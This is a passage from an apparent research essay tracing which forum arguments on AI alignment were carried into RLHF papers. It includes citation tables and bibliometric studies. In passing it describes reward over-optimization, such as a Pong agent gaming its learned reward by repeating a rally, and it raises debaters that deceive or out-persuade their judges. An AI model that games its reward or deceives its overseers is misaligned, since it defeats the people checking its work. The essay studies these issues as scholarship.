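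On Barnett's reading, earlier writers saw specification as an unsolved problem because no one could produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. He argued that GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, and that a programmer can consult it. Human values may be complicated, but "maximize what this function approves of" is a short instruction once the function exists. Barnett did not claim that earlier writers had predicted AI would fail to understand human values, and he warned against that reading at the top of the post.

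Defenders of the older arguments reply that they always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to know what people value. They say the hard part is making it care, since a model that answers moral questions correctly may still pursue something else. Barnett accepted the distinction between knowing and caring but maintained that specifying values had been a separate part of the problem, and that people should acknowledge progress on it. One commenter who agreed recalled that in 2007 forum writers thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that asking one would be too dangerous. The commenter counted it as a real change of view that a language model can do much of this without being a superintelligence.

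The defenders also argue that an approximate account of human values isn't good enough, because failed predictions correct a false belief about physics but nothing comparable corrects a slightly wrong goal. Barnett doubted that survival depends on an AI having anything as complete as humanity's extrapolated volition.

Barnett has the better case on the narrow point. GPT-4 judges ordinary situations much as people do, which counts against writers who argued that human values were too complex for anyone to specify. But this doesn't show how GPT-4's judgment would hold up as a target for optimization. Reward models were also useful for judging ordinary answers until researchers over-optimized against them.

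## Which arguments crossed and which did not

The table below shows how each of the fourteen papers treated each of the eight forum arguments. As before, *cited* means that the paper credits a forum text, and *carried* means that it credits academic work instead. Where a paper did more than one of these, the entry shows the fullest acknowledgment. The arguments that appear most often come first, and conference papers and preprints are in separate parts for comparison.

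Papers presented at NeurIPS:

| Argument | Preferences 2017 | Atari 2018 | Summaries 2020 | InstructGPT 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization of a proxy | carried | carried | carried | unsourced |
| Tasks people cannot judge | absent | absent | carried | absent |
| Systematic human error | absent | carried | carried | absent |
| Whose values count | absent | absent | unsourced | carried |
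| Unidentifiability | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Ambitious against narrow goals | absent | absent | absent | carried |
| Reward uncertainty | carried | absent | absent | absent |
| Emptiness of "maximizes a utility function" | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Preprints, starting with the three research proposals:

| Argument | Debate 2018 | Amplification 2018 | Reward modeling 2018 | Fine-tuning 2019 | Books 2021 | Assistant laboratory 2021 | Helpful and harmless 2022 | Critiques 2022 | Over-optimization 2022 | Constitutional AI 2022 |
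|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization of a proxy | absent | unsourced | carried | unsourced | absent | absent | unsourced | absent | cited | carried |
| Tasks people cannot judge | carried | unsourced | carried | carried | carried | carried | unsourced | cited | absent | carried |
| Systematic human error | carried | unsourced | carried | unsourced | absent | absent | absent | unsourced | carried | absent |
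| Whose values count | absent | absent | carried | absent | absent | carried | unsourced | absent | absent | unsourced |
| Unidentifiability | absent | unsourced | carried | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | carried | absent |
| Ambitious against narrow goals | absent | absent | unsourced | absent | absent | carried | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Reward uncertainty | absent | absent | carried | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
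| Emptiness of "maximizes a utility function" | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Several entries are judgment calls. Gao and colleagues took their taxonomy of Goodhart effects from an academic preprint, and the entry is "cited" only because they also refer to a blog post on Goodhart's law. InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant paper are credited with the distinction between ambitious and narrow goals because they cite Gabriel's discussion of possible alignment targets, which makes a similar distinction. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2017 that comparisons leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, but that ambiguity is harmless, so unidentifiability counts as absent there. The 2017 paper's entry for reward uncertainty is generous, because they wrote that they would ideally choose each question by the expected value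 of its answer, but the agent itself never acted on its uncertainty.

An argument appears in some form in 42 of the 112 entries. Of these, 26 credit academic work, 14 credit no source, and only two credit a forum text. Five of the fourteen papers cite a forum text somewhere, but three of them do so only for other points, such as an AI's ability to talk a person into something dangerous.

The share of "absent" entries differs little by venue. It is about two thirds for both the conference papers (21 of 32) and the seven preprints that aren't research proposals (38 of 56). The share is lower for the three proposals (11 of 24), mostly because *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* takes up seven of the eight arguments. No other paper takes up more than four.

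### How the ideas moved

Arguments could most obviously cross through a person who wrote for both audiences. Christiano made three of the arguments in the table well known: systematic error, tasks people cannot judge, and the distinction between ambitious and narrow goals. If coauthorship brought arguments into papers, these three should appear more often in the seven papers Christiano helped write. They appear in 10 of 21 possible entries for those papers and 11 of 21 for the other seven. The comparison is rough, because many of the other authors worked with Christiano or asked Christiano for comments and could have absorbed the ideas that way. Still, having Christiano as a coauthor was neither necessary nor sufficient for a paper to include one of these arguments.

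Turning a post into a paper had a clearer effect, mainly on who received credit. RLHF researchers who used Armstrong's theorem or Garrabrant's taxonomy cited the academic version. One coauthor estimated that expanding Garrabrant's post into the Goodhart preprint took several people about a hundred hours in total, on top of roughly fifty hours of discussion around the post itself. The preprint received seven citations in its first year and about fifty more by August 2022.

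DeepMind's agenda brought many arguments across at once. Its survey of alternatives covered IRL, cooperative IRL, debate and imitation of expert reasoning, with academic references for each. In the survey, Leike and colleagues also raised objections that an experimental paper might have no reason to mention, asking whether debate works for claims that are hard to fact-check and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. By 2019, Ziegler and colleagues could name amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling in a single sentence and cite a paper for each.

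An experiment could establish a point without anyone accepting the forum's version of it. Christiano and colleagues saw over-optimization in 2017 when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the general danger. Later papers measured the same kind of failure with increasing precision, and none of their results depended on assumptions about superintelligence.

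The last route, conversation, is visible only in acknowledgments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the published version of their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann thank sixteen people by name, including Christiano, Leike, Yudkowsky and Shah. The list includes three of the six people who wrote the 2017 preferences paper and three of the six who wrote DeepMind's agenda. They also cite an anonymous paper, then under conference review, whose method matches the experiment on learning biases that Shah and colleagues published in 2019.

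These acknowledgments show that the two groups were in contact, but not what anyone learned from it. Someone thanked for a conversation may have read the whole proof or answered only one question.

### Testing the explanations for missing arguments

One of the four conference papers cites a forum text, compared with four of the ten preprints. Conference papers would cite fewer posts if custom or reviewers discouraged it, but with so few papers the difference means little, and Shah and colleagues cited three in a peer-reviewed ICML paper. Authors seem to have preferred academic sources when they had a choice, since 26 of the 28 entries with a source cite academic work. This helps explain why the papers made so many of the forum arguments but cited the forum for so few, though it can't explain why a paper left out an argument, such as systematic error, that already had academic sources.

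The table gives almost no evidence that conference papers, which have page limits, left out more arguments than preprints. Page limits probably led some papers to drop a few references or a paragraph of discussion, as happened with the 2017 paper, but they don't explain why papers with unlimited space left out the same arguments.

Another possibility is that the missing arguments had no bearing on narrow tasks. If so, they should appear as the tasks become broader, and the question of whose values count follows this pattern closely. All four papers on general-purpose assistants raise it, but only two of the other ten do, and neither of those is about robots or games. One of the two is the 2020 summarization paper, written just before the tasks broadened. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they wrote that for tasks on which people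 disagree about the right behavior, researchers probably shouldn't treat their own labels as the standard, and labelers should include people from the groups a system affects.

The argument about systematic human error is an exception to this pattern. Christiano had trusted a simple error model only in narrow domains, so the argument should have become more prominent once labelers were judging advice, politics and ethics. Yet none of the four assistant papers discusses it as a problem for fitting the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that labelers preferred fluent but mistaken answers to admissions of ignorance, but they treated this as a limit on what labelers can detect. The papers that do discuss systematic errors are mostly about easier material, such as Atari clips and short summaries, where the researchers could see that the labelers were wrong.

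Researchers who disagreed with an argument had good reason to argue against it in print, and some did. Leike and colleagues set out their objections to cooperative IRL and wrote that even complete formal solutions to MIRI's theoretical problems would leave a gap between the theory and aligned agents in practice. These disagreements led to citations, but silent disagreement is much harder to detect. Shah's later view that the standard model of human choice was fairly reasonable is evidence that an informed researcher could set the forum argument aside on its merits, but it isn't evidence of what the researchers who wrote the RLHF papers thought.

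Some arguments also had sources in machine learning or psychology that were independent of the forums. Over-optimization is the best example, since researchers who optimized ROUGE scores or trained robots had encountered it themselves. Systematic error is a partial example. The debate paper credits psychologists, and Ibarz and colleagues credit earlier work on interactive training for the finding that people are bad at shaping rewards. *Concrete Problems* is less independent of the forums than it looks, because Christiano and Steinhardt helped write it. The main exception is the argument about tasks people cannot judge. It is tied for the most frequent in the table, but the papers cited for it are largely by Christiano, Irving, Leike and their collaborators, who are nearly the same people as its forum sources.

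The remaining explanation is that researchers left out arguments they couldn't turn into an experiment. This fits the order of the rows fairly well. The two most frequent arguments led to measurements or training methods, while the claim that any behavior maximizes some utility function led to neither and appears in none of the papers. But RLHF researchers also made little use of the mathematical model and worked examples of reward uncertainty that existed by 2016, or of the ways around unidentifiability that Shah and colleagues had tested by 2019.

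The experiment probably had to help with systems the researchers were already building. Reward uncertainty required reliable estimates of a neural network's uncertainty, and Leike and colleagues doubted that deep learning could provide them yet. Unidentifiability required an assumption about how choices reveal preferences, and every RLHF project had already made one. Experiments on over-optimization, by contrast, showed researchers when to stop training. This explanation fits more of the table than the others do, but eight arguments and fourteen papers by overlapping teams are too few to rule the others out.

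### Studies of the wider field

No study has traced these arguments from forum posts into papers. The closest is *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which compared 707 alignment papers on arXiv with 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum. A language model converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters, which the researchers named by looking at each cluster's most prolific authors and most common words.

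Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The forum-leaning clusters were alignment foundations, AI governance and value alignment, which includes learning what people prefer. The arXiv-leaning clusters were agent alignment, mostly about reinforcement learning, and tool alignment, mostly about language models. Armstrong had written the most texts on value alignment, with 54, followed by Steven Byrnes with 32, Christiano with 29, and Shah and Richard Ngo with 25 each. The leading authors on agent alignment were the Berkeley professors Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, though Armstrong was fifth. Christiano was among the five most prolific authors on tool alignment.

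This fits the picture of two literatures with a few people active in both, but the study has limits. Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the opening paragraphs instead. Some of the separation may therefore reflect how posts and papers begin rather than what they are about. The researchers acknowledge that choosing five clusters was partly subjective. Their first collection also had far fewer arXiv papers after 2019, and they suspected that their search had missed some. After they trained a classifier to find the missing papers, the number of relevant arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts. Similar wording also doesn't show whether one author had read another.

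Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined a different divide, the one between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about either field, and mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two fields.

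They also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. The share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many coauthors.

The study doesn't cover forum posts or preprints, so it can't measure the gap between forums and RLHF papers. Coauthorship would also be a misleading measure, because Christiano wrote for both audiences and a coauthorship map would show a strong link even where a paper left out his own argument. Roytburg and Miller caution that ideas may still have travelled between separate social circles. Their work is most relevant to the question of whose values count, which they describe as central to AI ethics. RLHF authors who wanted to raise that question could draw on a literature outside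 both the forums and technical safety research.

A larger count from 2026 shows how little peer-reviewed safety work existed when RLHF began. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
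| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

In 2019, there were very few recent, peer-reviewed safety papers from the leading conferences to cite. This makes the fourteen papers' heavy use of academic sources more notable, and it helps explain why many of those sources were preprints. Most of the growth in the number of safety papers at these conferences has come from outside the older safety community. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a verified link to a safety organization or funder on the team's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. Newer authors are probably less likely to have followed the forum debates of 2018.

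The count includes 457 papers on alignment training and 164 on scalable oversight, but only 27 on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is. These figures depend on how a language model classified borderline papers, and they exclude workshop papers, preprints and posts, where much safety research appears.

### Publishing forum posts as papers

Forum writers have debated whether to do more to make their work citable. In August 2022 one of them proposed also putting many more Alignment Forum posts on arXiv, so that academic search engines would find them, other researchers could see their citations, and people writing for machine learning conferences would have something more credible to cite than a post. A former research consultant who had summarized evidence for governments and companies supported the proposal, because those summaries almost always left out anything that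 academic databases didn't index.

Others doubted that the benefits were worth the effort. One reader thought a second copy on arXiv would add little except status, since a web search already led to the forum and a web page is easier to browse than a PDF. Another noted that some authors avoid publicity because they don't want to speed up AI development. A machine learning researcher who favored the idea still warned against flooding arXiv, and suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably didn't belong there.

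The process was also less predictable than the proposal assumed. arXiv rejected a well-regarded post on the inner workings of neural networks when its author submitted it as a plain PDF. The author then had it typeset like an academic paper, and arXiv rejected it again without giving a reason. Converting another post took more than a hundred hours. A coauthor thought much of that time was well spent, because it went into better figures, references and additional writing, but saw no value in adopting a more scholarly tone.

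Forum writers and academics each had difficulty understanding the other group's work. In a separate discussion, a forum writer described spending about two hours on academic safety papers. The writer could summarize what the researchers had done fairly quickly, but found it hard to work out why they thought it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Someone replied that academics face the same problem with the forum's enormous number of posts. Another participant suspected that each group took its own ignorance of the other's work as a sign that the other group was bad at explaining it.

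One participant blamed the distance between the two literatures largely on the lack of academic versions of forum arguments. The table supports this only in part. The theorem about preferences appeared in a 2018 NeurIPS paper, but only two of the fourteen papers cite it. The 2022 proposal listed "Eliciting latent knowledge" among the reports that probably belonged on arXiv, but the InstructGPT and critique papers had already cited the web version by then, and Bowman and colleagues cited it a few months later.
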